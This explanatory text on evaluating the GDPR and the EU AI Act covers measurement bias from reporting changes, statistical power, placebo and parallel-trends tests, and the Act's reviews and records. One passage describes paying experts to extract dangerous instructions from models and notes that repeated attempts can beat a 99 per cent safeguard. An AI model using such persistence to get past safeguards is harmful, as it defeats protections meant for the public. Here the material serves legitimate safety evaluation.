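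An experiment could test how official standards affect customers' choice of AI vendors. Researchers would show purchasing managers descriptions of vendors, randomly varying each vendor's size and whether it follows a standard. Suppose managers shortlist 60 per cent of large vendors and 30 per cent of small ones when neither follows a standard, and 65 and 55 per cent when both do. The standard would have reduced the large vendors' advantage from 30 percentage points to 10. Managers may choose differently when spending real money, so researchers should also check whether small vendors win more contracts after a standard comes out, compared with small vendors in fields that do not yet have one.

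## Measuring harms prevented when the law also changes the records

Compliance costs, lost investment and higher concentration are side effects of a law. The EU passed the GDPR to protect people's data, so a study of side effects alone can't show whether the law was worth having. CNIL, the French data protection authority, complains in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that economists have mainly studied the GDPR's costs and paid little attention to its benefits. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in showing those benefits. But Johnson, whose review reports mostly harm to firms, also found fewer studies of consumers, and he attributes this largely to the difficulty of measuring benefits.

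Compliance costs are better recorded than the harms a law prevents. A firm that hires a data protection officer enters the salary in its accounts, but nobody records the identity theft that didn't happen. Privacy also has no market price, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm that pays. CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) gives the example of a firm that would lose €400,000 in a data breach. If the firm considers only its own losses, it should spend €60,000 on security. If the breach would cost other people another €400,000, the best amount for society is about €126,000, but those people's savings never appear in the firm's accounts.

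Researchers also have to decide what counts as a benefit. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed 125 empirical studies of EU data protection law. They complain that people who call the GDPR a success or a failure rarely state their criteria, even though some changes, such as reduced data storage, are both a drawback of the law and one of its aims.

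### How reporting distorts the record

Even when a harm does leave a record, the law may change how often people report it:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share reported

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 serious incidents a year and companies report 30 per cent of them. A new law makes the systems safer and requires companies to report incidents. Incidents fall to 800, and the share reported doubles to 60 per cent. Reported incidents therefore rise from 300 to 480, a 60 per cent increase, even though actual incidents fell by 20 per cent. Evaluators should expect this effect under the AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents.

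Changes in reporting can also make a law look more effective than it is. If a law punishes companies for incidents, they may report only 20 per cent of them instead of 30. The number of recorded incidents would then fall by a third even if the law prevented none.

The evaluator has to divide the change in the record by the change in reporting to recover the true change. In the first example, the result is 1.6/2 = 0.8, a fall of 20 per cent. An evaluator who knows only that reporting rose by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5 can say that the change in true incidents was between a 7 per cent rise and a 36 per cent fall. More years of the same record would not narrow that range.

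### The precedent of data breach laws

Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states passed laws that require firms to tell people when someone steals or exposes their data. The laws should reduce identity theft because people who receive a warning can protect their accounts, and firms that want to avoid sending one can improve their security.

Counting breaches is a poor test of breach disclosure laws, because many breaches enter the statistics only once firms have to disclose them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, therefore used identity theft reports that victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. By the end of that period, 45 states had a disclosure law. The researchers compared changes in states with and without one, and found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent. The estimate in an earlier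 draft was 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8.

Victims' reports are also subject to what the researchers call awareness bias. A new law gets people talking about identity theft, so more victims may report it, which would make the law look less effective than it is. To control for this, the researchers counted how often two newspapers in each state mentioned identity theft. The result held, although press coverage is only a rough measure of what victims know.

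The draft describes the 5.7 per cent as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the data cover all identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets. In two studies the draft cites, 26.5 and 35 per cent of cases came from firms. If the law affected only those cases, they must have fallen by 16 to 22 per cent to bring the total down by 5.7 per cent. That is a large effect for a warning letter, since 44 per cent of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored theirs, so most of the effect would probably have to come from better security.

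Later findings are mixed. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used a version of synthetic control designed for states that adopt laws at different times. He found that basic notification duties reduced identity theft reports by about 3 to 5 per cent, while a duty to inform a state regulator reduced them by about 10 per cent. Reports rose by about 5 per cent where firms had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk. Kesari calls such rules counterproductive. People who get many pointless warnings may start to ignore them, but the warnings may also have led more people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

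Greenwood and Vaaler counted breaches instead, and reported no decrease in their number or size after the laws (*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*). This result is hard to interpret, because if actual breaches fell by 20 per cent and the share that became public rose by 25 per cent, the count would not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). After two decades of these laws, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the question of whether they work as far from settled.

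CNIL used the American estimates to calculate a benefit for Europe. It took the cost of identity theft from a survey of 6,394 people in six European countries and scaled it up to all adult internet users in the EU. It then assumed that the GDPR's duty to notify people had reduced identity theft by either 2.5 per cent, the figure from another American study, or 6.1 per cent. This gave a benefit of €585 million to €1.4 billion, apparently over four years.

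The calculation uses no data on how common identity theft was in Europe after the GDPR, so it would give the same answer even if the GDPR had prevented no thefts. About 30 per cent of the total is business that companies lose when victims become wary of buying online. CNIL had data on this for only 18 weeks after a theft, and assumed that the caution fades by either 0.5 or 1 per cent a week. The slower rate doubles the loss per victim, from €206 to €412. But the estimate covers only one duty and four kinds of identity theft, so the GDPR's full benefit for security could be much larger.

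### Lost visits or missing records

The GDPR also changed the records that researchers use to measure its costs. In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) studied 1,084 online firms that measure their traffic with Adobe's software. After May 2018, the software recorded about 12 per cent fewer page views and about 12 per cent less revenue from EU users than the previous year's pattern would suggest.

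Some people may have stopped visiting, for instance because the sites sent fewer marketing emails. Others may have visited as before but refused to let Adobe record it. Lost visits are a cost of the law, whereas unrecorded visits are a sign that it works, because the GDPR gives people the right to refuse. The researchers could not observe who refused, so they calculated bounds. Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented site:

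| | Before the GDPR | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded visits | 900 | 600 |
| Page views per recorded visit | 4 | 5 |
| Recorded page views | 3,600 | 3,000 |

At one extreme, all 300 visits missing from the records took place, but the visitors refused to be recorded. In that case the site lost no traffic, and all 600 missing page views happened but went unrecorded.

At the other extreme, the researchers assume the lowest refusal rate the numbers allow. Recorded visits now average 5 page views, while all visits used to average 4, so the people who refuse must have viewed fewer pages than the rest. The refusal rate is lowest if they viewed only one page per visit, the minimum possible. They would then make up a quarter of visits, because 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.

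In that case, 675 of the original 900 visits came from people who accept recording. Only 600 of these are left, so the site lost 75, or one in nine. If it lost the same share of the other 225 visits, that is another 25. The real loss is then 75 × 5 + 25 × 1 = 400 page views, and the other 200 page views happened but were not recorded. The law therefore reduced this site's page views by between 0 and 400.

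The upper bound depends on the assumption that the law drove away both groups equally and did not change how many pages a visitor views. If the law instead mainly drove away casual visitors, who click on an advert, look at one page and leave, average page views per visit would rise even if nobody refused recording, and the whole loss could be real.

Goldberg reported in SIEPR's *Balancing act* (2023) that between 0.6 and 11.7 per cent of users on the actual sites refused. In a 2021 interview, the Marketing Science Institute's *How the GDPR Impacted Firms’ Online Visibility and Revenues*, he gave a range of 4 to 15 per cent, so anyone who quotes these bounds should name the version. The 2023 range is so wide that refusal could explain almost all of the 12 per cent fall or hardly any of it.

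To show that at least some of the loss was real, the researchers compared traffic by how people reached a site. In the interview, Johnson said that traffic from emails and display adverts, which rely on personal data, had fallen by about 20 per cent, while direct traffic had fallen by about 10 per cent. If people who arrive through an advert are no more likely than others to refuse recording, refusal can't explain the extra fall of about 10 percentage points. From this, the researchers concluded that the GDPR had reduced actual revenue by at least 0.4 per cent.

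The evidence in the published paper's appendix is narrower. Recorded page views fell by about 26 per cent for display adverts, but the 10 per cent fall for email was close to the 9 per cent fall for direct visits. The revenue result is also less robust than the page-view result. With synthetic control, recorded revenue fell by only 1.4 per cent, and about a fifth of the placebo tests produced a result at least as extreme.

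### Who disappears from the data

Missing records matter more when the people who drop out of the data differ from those who remain. Aridor, Che and Salz (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation*, used data from a company that collects people's searches on travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the company received less data, and the users it could still observe had longer search histories.

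Johnson describes two explanations. People who like a site may be more willing to use it and to accept tracking. Or the people who now refuse may be the ones who used to delete their cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning browser. After each deletion, the company counted them as a new user with a short history.

Suppose Anna makes five searches and deletes her cookies after each one, while Ben makes ten and never deletes them. The company sees six users with an average of 2.5 searches. When the GDPR lets Anna refuse cookies, the company sees one user with ten searches. The average has quadrupled, although neither of them searches more than before.

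The same could happen with AI. If a law lets job applicants opt out of automated screening, those who expect the software to treat them badly may be the first to opt out. The vendor's data would then show fairer results even if the software had not changed.

### Records that the regulated firm does not write

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by using evidence that doesn't depend on what the regulated firm reports. To measure discrimination in hiring, for example, researchers can send employers pairs of fictional applications with equal qualifications, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Suppose that before the law, men get interviews for 20 per cent of applications and women for 14 per cent, and that afterwards the figures are 19 and 16. If the gap in a similar city without the law stays at 6 points, the law seems to have cut the gap from 6 points to 3.

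A test of this kind measures the whole decision, including what the recruiter does with the software's score. The whole decision is what matters to applicants, but the test can't show whether the software or the recruiter changed. It also works badly for jobs that employers fill through referrals and for software that scores video interviews. Because the test takes up recruiters' time, researchers should send no more applications than they need.

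Researchers can also test products directly. Kesari cites a study by Kubíček and colleagues, who registered with 1,000 websites and checked the emails they received for breaches of the GDPR. For AI, researchers could ask the same medical chatbots the same questions every year. They should use ordinary customer accounts, so that the company can't give them a special version, and keep some questions secret, so that developers can't train on them.

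Product tests measure how often a product fails, not how much harm it does. If a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers falls from 4 to 3 per cent while its use doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 questions, the number of dangerous answers rises from 40 to 60. Evaluators should report both the rate, which shows whether the product became safer, and the count, which shows how many people it could hurt.

Complaints and court cases come from the people affected, but a law can increase both by telling people about their rights or giving them a new reason to sue. The number of complaints also depends on whether they get through, and most test calls about New York's hiring law did not. One partial remedy is to compare complaints about what the law covers with complaints about something it doesn't. Romanosky and colleagues controlled for reports of other kinds of fraud, which the Federal Trade Commission collects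 in almost the same way as reports of identity theft. If both kinds rise together, people have probably become more willing to report. Court cases can also take years and often end in a confidential settlement.

Household surveys include harms that nobody reported. CNIL's *Cybercrime* describes them as the only way to observe how likely a cyber incident is. The surveys need large samples because a few victims lose far more than the rest. In the European survey behind CNIL's estimate, the average loss from identity theft involving a bank account was between €203 and €1,396.

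A survey also can't count harms that people don't notice. A rejected applicant rarely knows whether software misjudged her, and 56 per cent of the identity theft victims in an American phone survey did not know how the theft had happened. Questions should be about events rather than feelings. According to Li and colleagues, a survey of more than 26,000 European internet users found that people who knew more about privacy also worried more about it. A law that informed people well could make them safer but more worried.

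Hospitals and insurers keep records for their own purposes, so a law on AI is less likely to change what they write down. If a rule makes diagnostic software more accurate, hospitals that use it should diagnose fewer cancers late. But the effect may be too small to detect. If software errors cause 2 per cent of late diagnoses and the rule prevents half of those errors, late diagnoses fall by only 1 per cent. Insurance payouts can also change because insurers rewrite their policies, for example to exclude damage caused by AI.

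With two independent lists of incidents, evaluators can estimate the total number of incidents, including those on neither list. Suppose a regulator's list has 300 incidents and a list of patients' complaints has 200, 60 of which are also on the regulator's list. The regulator's list then includes 30 per cent of the incidents that patients complained about. If it also includes 30 per cent of all incidents, there were 1,000 incidents in total (300/0.30). Repeating the estimate after the law takes effect shows whether incidents or reporting changed. The estimate is too low if serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which is probably common.

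### Putting a price on a right

A law can benefit people without preventing an accident or crime. For example, a person may value the right to have a company delete her data even if nobody would ever have misused it. Researchers can estimate what such rights are worth by asking people to choose between versions of a service that differ in price and in the rights they offer. If many people choose to pay €2 more for one additional right, that right is worth at least €2 to them.

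Johnson's review describes a survey of Polish university students that Sobolewski and Paliński ran before the GDPR applied. The students placed a similar value on the right to deletion, the right to object to profiling, and the right to more information about how firms use their data. The estimated value of the right to move data to another company was slightly negative, but not statistically different from zero. The students valued the four rights together at €6.50 per person per month.

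If we multiply that by 12 months and about 450 million people, the GDPR is worth €35 billion a year, more than twice the €16 billion that Demirer and colleagues estimated as its cost to firms. This doesn't show that the law's benefits exceed its costs, because Polish students don't represent everyone in the EU and they weren't spending real money. Adding up the values of separate rights may also exaggerate the total, since someone who would pay €2 for any one of four rights may not pay €8 for all of them.

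The students also valued the rights as the survey described them, before anyone knew how well they would work. A right to deletion is worth less if companies ignore requests. Johnson warns against assuming that many people use their new rights. A right can still be valuable to people who never use it, as insurance is. A better study would survey a random sample of adults, including some who had already tried to use the right, and have them choose between real services.

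### Disasters that do not happen

Some AI rules aim to prevent disasters that have never happened, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. Counting incidents can't show whether such rules work. Suppose that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year without a law, and that an effective law would halve this. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 90 per cent without the law and 95 per cent with it. An evaluator who starts out thinking the law is as likely to work as to do nothing should, after ten years without a disaster, raise the chance that it works from 50 to 51 per cent (0.951/(0.951 + 0.904)). A single disaster wouldn't prove that the law had failed either, since the law might have prevented others.

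Evaluators therefore have to rely on intermediate evidence. They can pay experts to try to get dangerous instructions out of a model, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. If the same experts needed an hour before the law and a month after it, the safeguards have improved. Evaluators can also check whether a developer has ever delayed a release because of a failed test, and how quickly it fixes weaknesses that outsiders report.

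Such tests can't prove that a model is safe, because an attacker may find a method that the testers missed. Even if a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts, someone who tries 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A perfect safeguard on one model won't prevent harm if the attacker can switch to a model without one. Blocking instructions may also make little difference if the hard part is obtaining the materials. Evaluators must also show that the developer would not have added the safeguard without the law.

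None of this gives a number that an evaluator can add to the other benefits. Multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss would produce one, but changing the guess from one in a million to one in ten thousand would increase the result a hundredfold. A more honest approach is to calculate how effective the law would have to be to justify its cost. If a law costs €1 billion a year and a disaster would cost €1 trillion, the law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is plausible if the chance without the law was 1 per cent, but impossible if it was 0.01 per cent.

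## Judging whether an estimate is precise and robust

Even with a sensible comparison group and reliable records, a study can fail to support any conclusion because its estimate is too noisy or depends on one doubtful choice. Readers can check for both problems using the numbers a good paper reports. It makes sense to check precision first, because a result that could easily be due to chance needs no other explanation.

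### The smallest effect a study can find

The standard error of an estimate measures how much it would typically vary by chance. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of finding. By convention, a good chance means 80 per cent (the study's "power"), and finding an effect means getting a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2016), in *The power of bias in economics research*, explain the rule that follows:

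minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall short of the threshold, because estimates scatter around the truth. If the true effect were 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, the chance of a significant estimate would rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

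Suppose that without the law, founders would open 2,000 AI start-ups a year in the EU, and that the estimate of the law's effect has a standard error of 120 start-ups. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 120 = 336 start-ups, or 17 per cent. If the law prevents 200 start-ups a year, the study has only a 38 per cent chance of a significant result.

Now suppose the study estimates a loss of 150 start-ups, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 385 to a gain of 85. This estimate is not statistically significant, but it does not show that the law had no effect. The law may have prevented almost a fifth of all new AI start-ups. To show that a law did little harm, a study needs an interval that contains only small effects, such as −40 to +30.

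Noisy studies also mislead when they find a significant effect. In this example, only estimates of 235 or more are significant, so every significant estimate of a loss overstates the true loss of 200. Those estimates would average about 320. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues warn that when power is low, a significant estimate may even have the wrong sign. Ioannidis and colleagues examined 64,076 estimates from 159 areas of economics and found a median power of 18 per cent or less. They concluded that nearly 80 per cent of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two.

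Readers can apply the rule to any published standard error. Kässi and Lehdonvirta estimate that data-transfer laws bring in 0.8 data centres a year, with a standard error of 1.2, so their study could reliably detect only gains of about 3.4 or more. Readers should compare that figure with the smallest gain that would matter to a legislator. Calculating power from the study's own estimate is circular and adds little information beyond the p-value.

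### Why 27 countries can count as one

The standard error itself may be far too small. The usual formulas assume that regulated units vary independently, but the 27 member states share one law and many of the same economic shocks. Ignoring noise in the comparison group:

standard error² = (shared noise)² + (each country's own noise)² / number of countries

If shared events typically move EU funding by 8 per cent, and each country's own events move its funding by 20 per cent, the true standard error across the 27 member states is √(8² + 20²/27), or 8.9 per cent. If the software is set to treat the countries as independent, it gives 20/√27, or 3.8 per cent. It can't detect the shared noise, because shared events move funding in every member state together, as the law would. The study then seems able to detect an effect of 11 per cent, although the smallest it can detect is 25 per cent.

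Data on 10,000 firms would not help much. They would shrink the second term almost to zero, but the 8 per cent would remain.

Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated how often standard tests give false alarms when few units are treated. Their data had 100 comparison units and no true effect, so a test at the 5 per cent level should have given a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. It did so 84 per cent of the time with one treated unit and 15 per cent with five. With a single treated unit, the regression fits that unit perfectly, so its estimated noise is zero. Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting the usual clustered standard errors when only one cluster is treated.

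The EU is more than one case, because member states have their own economies and may enforce the Act differently. But a comparison of two product categories within the EU, such as credit scoring and fraud detection, has only one regulated case.

### Placebo countries and placebo dates

A placebo test estimates the "effect" of the law where there was no law, as Tomić and Dragičević did when they ranked the EU among 12 places. The p-value is the share of places, counting the EU itself, whose result is at least as large as the EU's:

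p-value = (1 + number of placebo results at least as large) / (1 + number of comparison countries)

If 2 of 24 comparison countries have a gap at least as large as the EU's, the p-value is 3/25, or 0.12, which means gaps of that size are fairly common without the law.

Even if no placebo result is as large as the EU's, the p-value can't fall below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of comparison countries or regions. That rules out a significant result in many small studies:

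| Comparison places | Example | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ion: France against the United Kingdom | 0.50 |
| 3 | Soares: Europe's crypto law against California, Hong Kong and Singapore | 0.25 |
| 11 | Tomić and Dragičević: AI patents | 0.08 |
| 20 | | 0.048 |

If the minimum is high, a comparison of places can't distinguish the law's effect from chance without further assumptions, but the law may still have had an effect.

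The placebo test assumes that funding in the comparison countries is about as noisy as in the EU. That is doubtful, because funding in a small country can double when one company raises money, while the EU total averages over 27 countries. If the placebo results vary more than the EU's would, the test will miss real effects. Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction that rescales each country's noise according to its size.

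Researchers can also rerun the estimate with a false date for the law, as Frey and Presidente did for the GDPR. The false period has to end before firms began to anticipate the law. But tests with false dates from the 2010s measure only how noisy AI funding was before ChatGPT, and funding may be much noisier now.

### How large a departure would overturn the result

Difference-in-differences relies on parallel trends, which nobody can verify. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose that researchers work out how unequal the trends would have to be to change the conclusion. They use the years before the law as a yardstick:

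largest yearly divergence after the law ≤ M × largest yearly divergence before it

Suppose that in the years before a law, the gap between the EU and its comparison group changed by 3, 1 and 4 percentage points from one year to the next. In the law's first year, the estimated effect is −10 points. With M = 1, unequal trends could account for up to 4 points in either direction, so the true effect lies between −14 and −6. The range reaches zero when M = 10/4, or 2.5, which researchers call the breakdown value.

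If the groups' trends differ, the gap between them can grow each year. By the second year, M = 1 allows a divergence of 8 points, so an estimate of −10 for that year has a breakdown value of only 1.25. Sampling error lowers breakdown values further. The full method accounts for this error, including the uncertainty about how far the groups had diverged before the law.

Rambachan and Roth apply the method to French restaurants, whose value-added tax fell from 19.6 to 5.5 per cent in July 2009. With M = 1, the confidence interval for the effect on profits that year runs from about 7 to 36 per cent, and the breakdown value is about 2. For the average over four years, the interval already includes zero at M = 1. Even a breakdown value of 2 may not be safe here, because 2009 was a year of deep recession, which could have affected restaurants and other firms differently. *High Volume Low Complexity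 Surgical Hubs in England* (2026), a study of doctors' productivity, reports a much lower breakdown value of about 0.06, so a divergence about one-sixteenth as large as the worst earlier one would be enough to overturn the finding.

How much divergence the test allows depends on which earlier years the researcher includes. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) leaves out the pandemic, because its disruption would have made the allowed divergence enormous. For a study of the AI Act that covers 2023, M = 1 is probably too lenient a test, because the years before 2021 contain nothing like the ChatGPT boom and so would allow too little divergence.

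If two groups were already drifting apart steadily before the law, it makes more sense to assume the trend continued and ask how far it would have to depart from a straight line to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth did this for a study of US laws that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. The original estimate suggested that the laws reduced later employment among women who had gone to school under them. Once they allowed the earlier downward trend to continue in a straight line, the estimated effect became positive.

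A firm's reaction to a law before it takes effect can look like an unequal trend. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) extends the method to account for anticipation and unequal trends together. It produces a curve that shows, for each amount of anticipation, how much the trends can differ before the conclusion no longer holds.

### Many outcomes and many choices

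A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Graham and Nur Akcan found a difference in only one of their data sources, which was a reason for caution. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which for 20 tests gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. But this raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 3.9 standard errors, so naming one main outcome in advance is usually better.

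Researchers also make choices that readers never see. Four possible start dates, three comparison groups, three outcomes and two scales give 72 estimates. If the law did nothing, about four of them would still be significant by chance, and researchers may report only those. Marginal Revolution's *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024) quotes a study by Askarov and colleagues concluding that 66 per cent of the significant results in the top five economics journals had been selected for significance.

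Reasonable choices can also change a figure. NBER's summary of the GDPR venture capital study gives a 21 per cent fall in deals led by US investors. The current abstract of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* gives a 19.2 per cent relative fall in deals with US investors and no EU ones, comparing industries that depend more on data with those that depend less. Both use data from 2014 to 2019. Because the decline eased over time, a study that stopped at the end of 2018 might well have found a larger decline. The definition of Europe can matter even more. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, IT infrastructure took 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but 28 per cent when the data covered only the EU's 27 members.

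Preregistration limits this freedom. Before seeing the data, researchers publish a dated plan that fixes the main outcome, start date, time window, comparison group, scale and method. They can still depart from the plan, but readers will know which analyses they chose afterwards. A plan is most convincing when the data don't exist yet. Researchers who register a study of the high-risk rules before December 2027 can't have seen the results, but someone who registers a study of 2024 funding may already have seen the data.

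A registered plan can still contain a bad comparison, so researchers should also publish the estimates that other reasonable choices produce. Readers can then see whether the main result is typical.

### Who paid for the study

A paper should name its funders, as Johnson does in his review of GDPR research. Readers should also find out who supplied the data and whether the funder could stop publication. A lobby group that commissions five studies and releases only one can mislead people even if that study is flawless.

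Funding by an interested party is a reason to check a study's method, but it doesn't prove the study is wrong. One useful check is whether the study could have produced the opposite result. The App Association's formula for the cost of delays and CNIL's calculation of the GDPR's benefits both fail this check, although the first came from an industry group and the second from a regulator.

### Appraising a headline

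Suppose a newspaper reports that the AI Act cut start-up funding by 15 per cent. The invented study behind the story compares AI start-ups in the EU with those in 20 other countries, before and after the Act entered into force in August 2024. EU start-ups raised €8.5 billion in the following year, and the comparison suggests they would have raised €10 billion without the Act. The study covers 4,000 start-ups, and its estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

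The study's standard error treats the start-ups as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. That standard error gives a minimum detectable effect of 14 per cent and a confidence interval from −25 to −5 per cent. But when we run the placebo test, 6 of the 20 other countries show a gap of at least 15 per cent in either direction. Counting the country studied, the p-value is 7/21, or 0.33. If the placebo results have a standard deviation of 15 points, the study can reliably detect only a cut of about 42 per cent or more.

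The size of single deals explains some of this noise. The French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in one round in 2025, according to a source that the OECD cites. A single deal of that size would more than close the €1.5 billion gap. The number of deals in this study fell by only 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

Before the Act, the gap between the EU and the other countries changed by up to 10 points in a year. Even if we accept the reported standard error, the end of the interval nearest zero is −5, so the breakdown value is roughly 0.5. This means a divergence half as large as the largest one before the Act would be enough to explain the result, and the American AI boom could easily have caused one that large.

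The study also uses 2021, a record year for venture capital, as its only baseline. With 2018 to 2020 as the baseline, the estimate shrinks to −4 per cent. The researchers tested five outcomes without registering an analysis plan, and reported the one significant result in their press release. The newspaper didn't mention that an association of start-ups paid for the study.

None of this shows that the Act was harmless, because with a standard error of 15 points, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 44 per cent to a rise of 14 per cent. An accurate headline would be "EU AI startups raised less than expected, but it is unclear whether AI Act is to blame".

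## What to record from the start

Evaluators can redo a bad analysis later, but they can't go back and collect missing data on how hiring tools treated applicants before the AI Act's high-risk rules applied. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which leaves a year to collect a baseline. The Act already requires firms and authorities to keep many records, but most of these are meant for supervising products and leave out much of what an evaluation needs.

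### When the official reviews fall

The Commission has to review the Act on a fixed calendar, which the European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, it left the review dates unchanged, so the reviews will have less to observe:

| Report due | Main subject | Annex III rules in use for | Annex I rules in use for |
|---|---|---|---|
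| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Supervision and the lists of regulated uses | 8 months | 0 months |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole | 20 months | 12 months |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement | 44 months | 36 months |

The 2028 report is due too early to include any evidence on the effects of the high-risk rules. It is due the day the rules for products such as medical devices start to apply. The rules for hiring and credit software will have applied for eight months by then, instead of the 24 originally planned.

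The 2029 report is more promising, but the Commission needs time to write it. If its data end in December 2028, they will cover 13 months of the Annex III rules and five of the Annex I rules. Because systems already on sale are exempt, the rules will also reach the market slowly. If vendors replace or redesign a fifth of their products each year, the rules would cover only about 22 per cent of the products on sale after 13 months. If the rules cut the error rate of a regulated product by 10 per cent, the average error rate across all products would fall by about 2 per cent, which few studies could detect.

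The 2029 report can therefore describe early costs, registrations and inspections, but hardly any prevented harm. By August 2031, on the same assumption, the rules would cover 73 per cent of products for Annex III uses. But the 2031 report is only required to cover enforcement, and the next general report is not due until 2033. The Commission should plan to include outcomes in the 2031 report, which Article 112 does not prevent.

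### Official questions that need no counterfactual

Article 112 also lists what the 2028 report must consider, including authorities' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies that enter the market after the Act applies. If 400 companies enter, that count alone won't show whether the Act raised or lowered the number, which might have been 300 or 500 without it. The article doesn't require a figure for earlier years, other countries or companies that left the market.

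The AI Office has to develop a methodology for these reviews, but that methodology is meant to assess how risky different uses of AI are, so that the Commission can decide which to regulate. It will not show what the regulation has changed.

The Commission also has general guidelines for evaluating EU laws, which use five criteria. Effectiveness is whether a law achieved its aims, and efficiency is whether the results justified the costs. Relevance is whether the aims still fit people's needs, coherence is whether the law fits with other laws, and EU added value is whether the EU achieved more than member states could have alone.

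An evaluation can address all five criteria by describing only trends and opinions, although the guidelines encourage evaluators to look for cause and effect. Relevance and coherence are mostly not about effects, so they don't need a counterfactual. Effectiveness, efficiency and EU added value do, but officials can write an answer without one. If complaints about biased hiring software fall by 10 per cent, officials can report progress towards the Act's aims, even if complaints would have fallen by 15 per cent without the Act. For EU added value, they can cite what governments and trade associations said in a consultation.

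National authorities must give the Commission information for these reviews on request and without undue delay. The Commission could ask for baseline data in 2027 instead of waiting until the first report is nearly due. The duty doesn't cover firms, so the Commission would still need surveys to learn about their costs.

### What the Act's own records contain

The Act creates five main kinds of record that could help an evaluator:

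| Record | Content | Who can see it | From when | What it could help measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Systems with Annex III uses, their purpose and status | Mostly the public | Probably late 2027 | Products entering and leaving the market |
| Serious incident reports | Deaths, serious injuries, violations of rights and similar harms | Authorities and the Commission | In practice, when the high-risk rules start | Harms, if the evaluator also knows how reporting changed |
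| Post-market monitoring | Providers' data on how a product performs in use | The provider, and authorities on request | When the high-risk rules start | Changes in accuracy or bias |
| Authorities' reports | Fines, staff and budgets | The Commission, and partly the public | August 2025 | Strength of enforcement |
| Sandbox reports | Results of supervised tests of new AI | Authorities, with public versions or summaries | A year after each sandbox opens | What firms and authorities learn from testing |

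The database will be the most useful of these to outsiders because most of it has to be public and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. The Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what providers of high-risk systems must enter, including their name, the system's purpose, the countries where it is available, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. They don't have to enter a launch date, the number of users or a standard company number.

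Many high-risk systems will be missing from the EU database. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a trial version of the database explain that only systems listed in Annex III need to register, so a surgical robot does not. Systems that manage water or electricity supplies go into national registers. Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies need not, so the database may show that a city uses a certain hiring tool but not that a bank does. Exempt older products probably don't have to register either. If so, the number of entries will grow as vendors replace old products, even if the market stays the same size.

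The database will still include products with listed uses whose vendors claim that they pose no significant risk, although earlier drafts of the 2026 amendment would have left them out, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. This helps evaluators, who can compare these products with similar high-risk systems, though the comparison is imperfect because vendors decide for themselves whether to claim the exemption. The amendment removed the list of countries where each of these products is on sale, so researchers can't use the database to see whether more vendors claim the exemption in countries with lenient authorities.

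The database will also arrive late. The duty to register formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. The amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not the article on registering one. Whatever the law requires of firms in the meantime, the database will provide at most a few months of baseline data.

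Providers have to keep their entries up to date, so new information may replace the old. Researchers should therefore save a copy of the whole database every week. The first copy that includes a product would give a rough launch date, since providers must register before they put a system on the market.

Incident reports will be harder to obtain because Article 73 does not give the public access to them. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if somebody died, and within two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They report to the authority of the country where the incident happened, or to the AI Office for systems it supervises. National authorities then notify the Commission.

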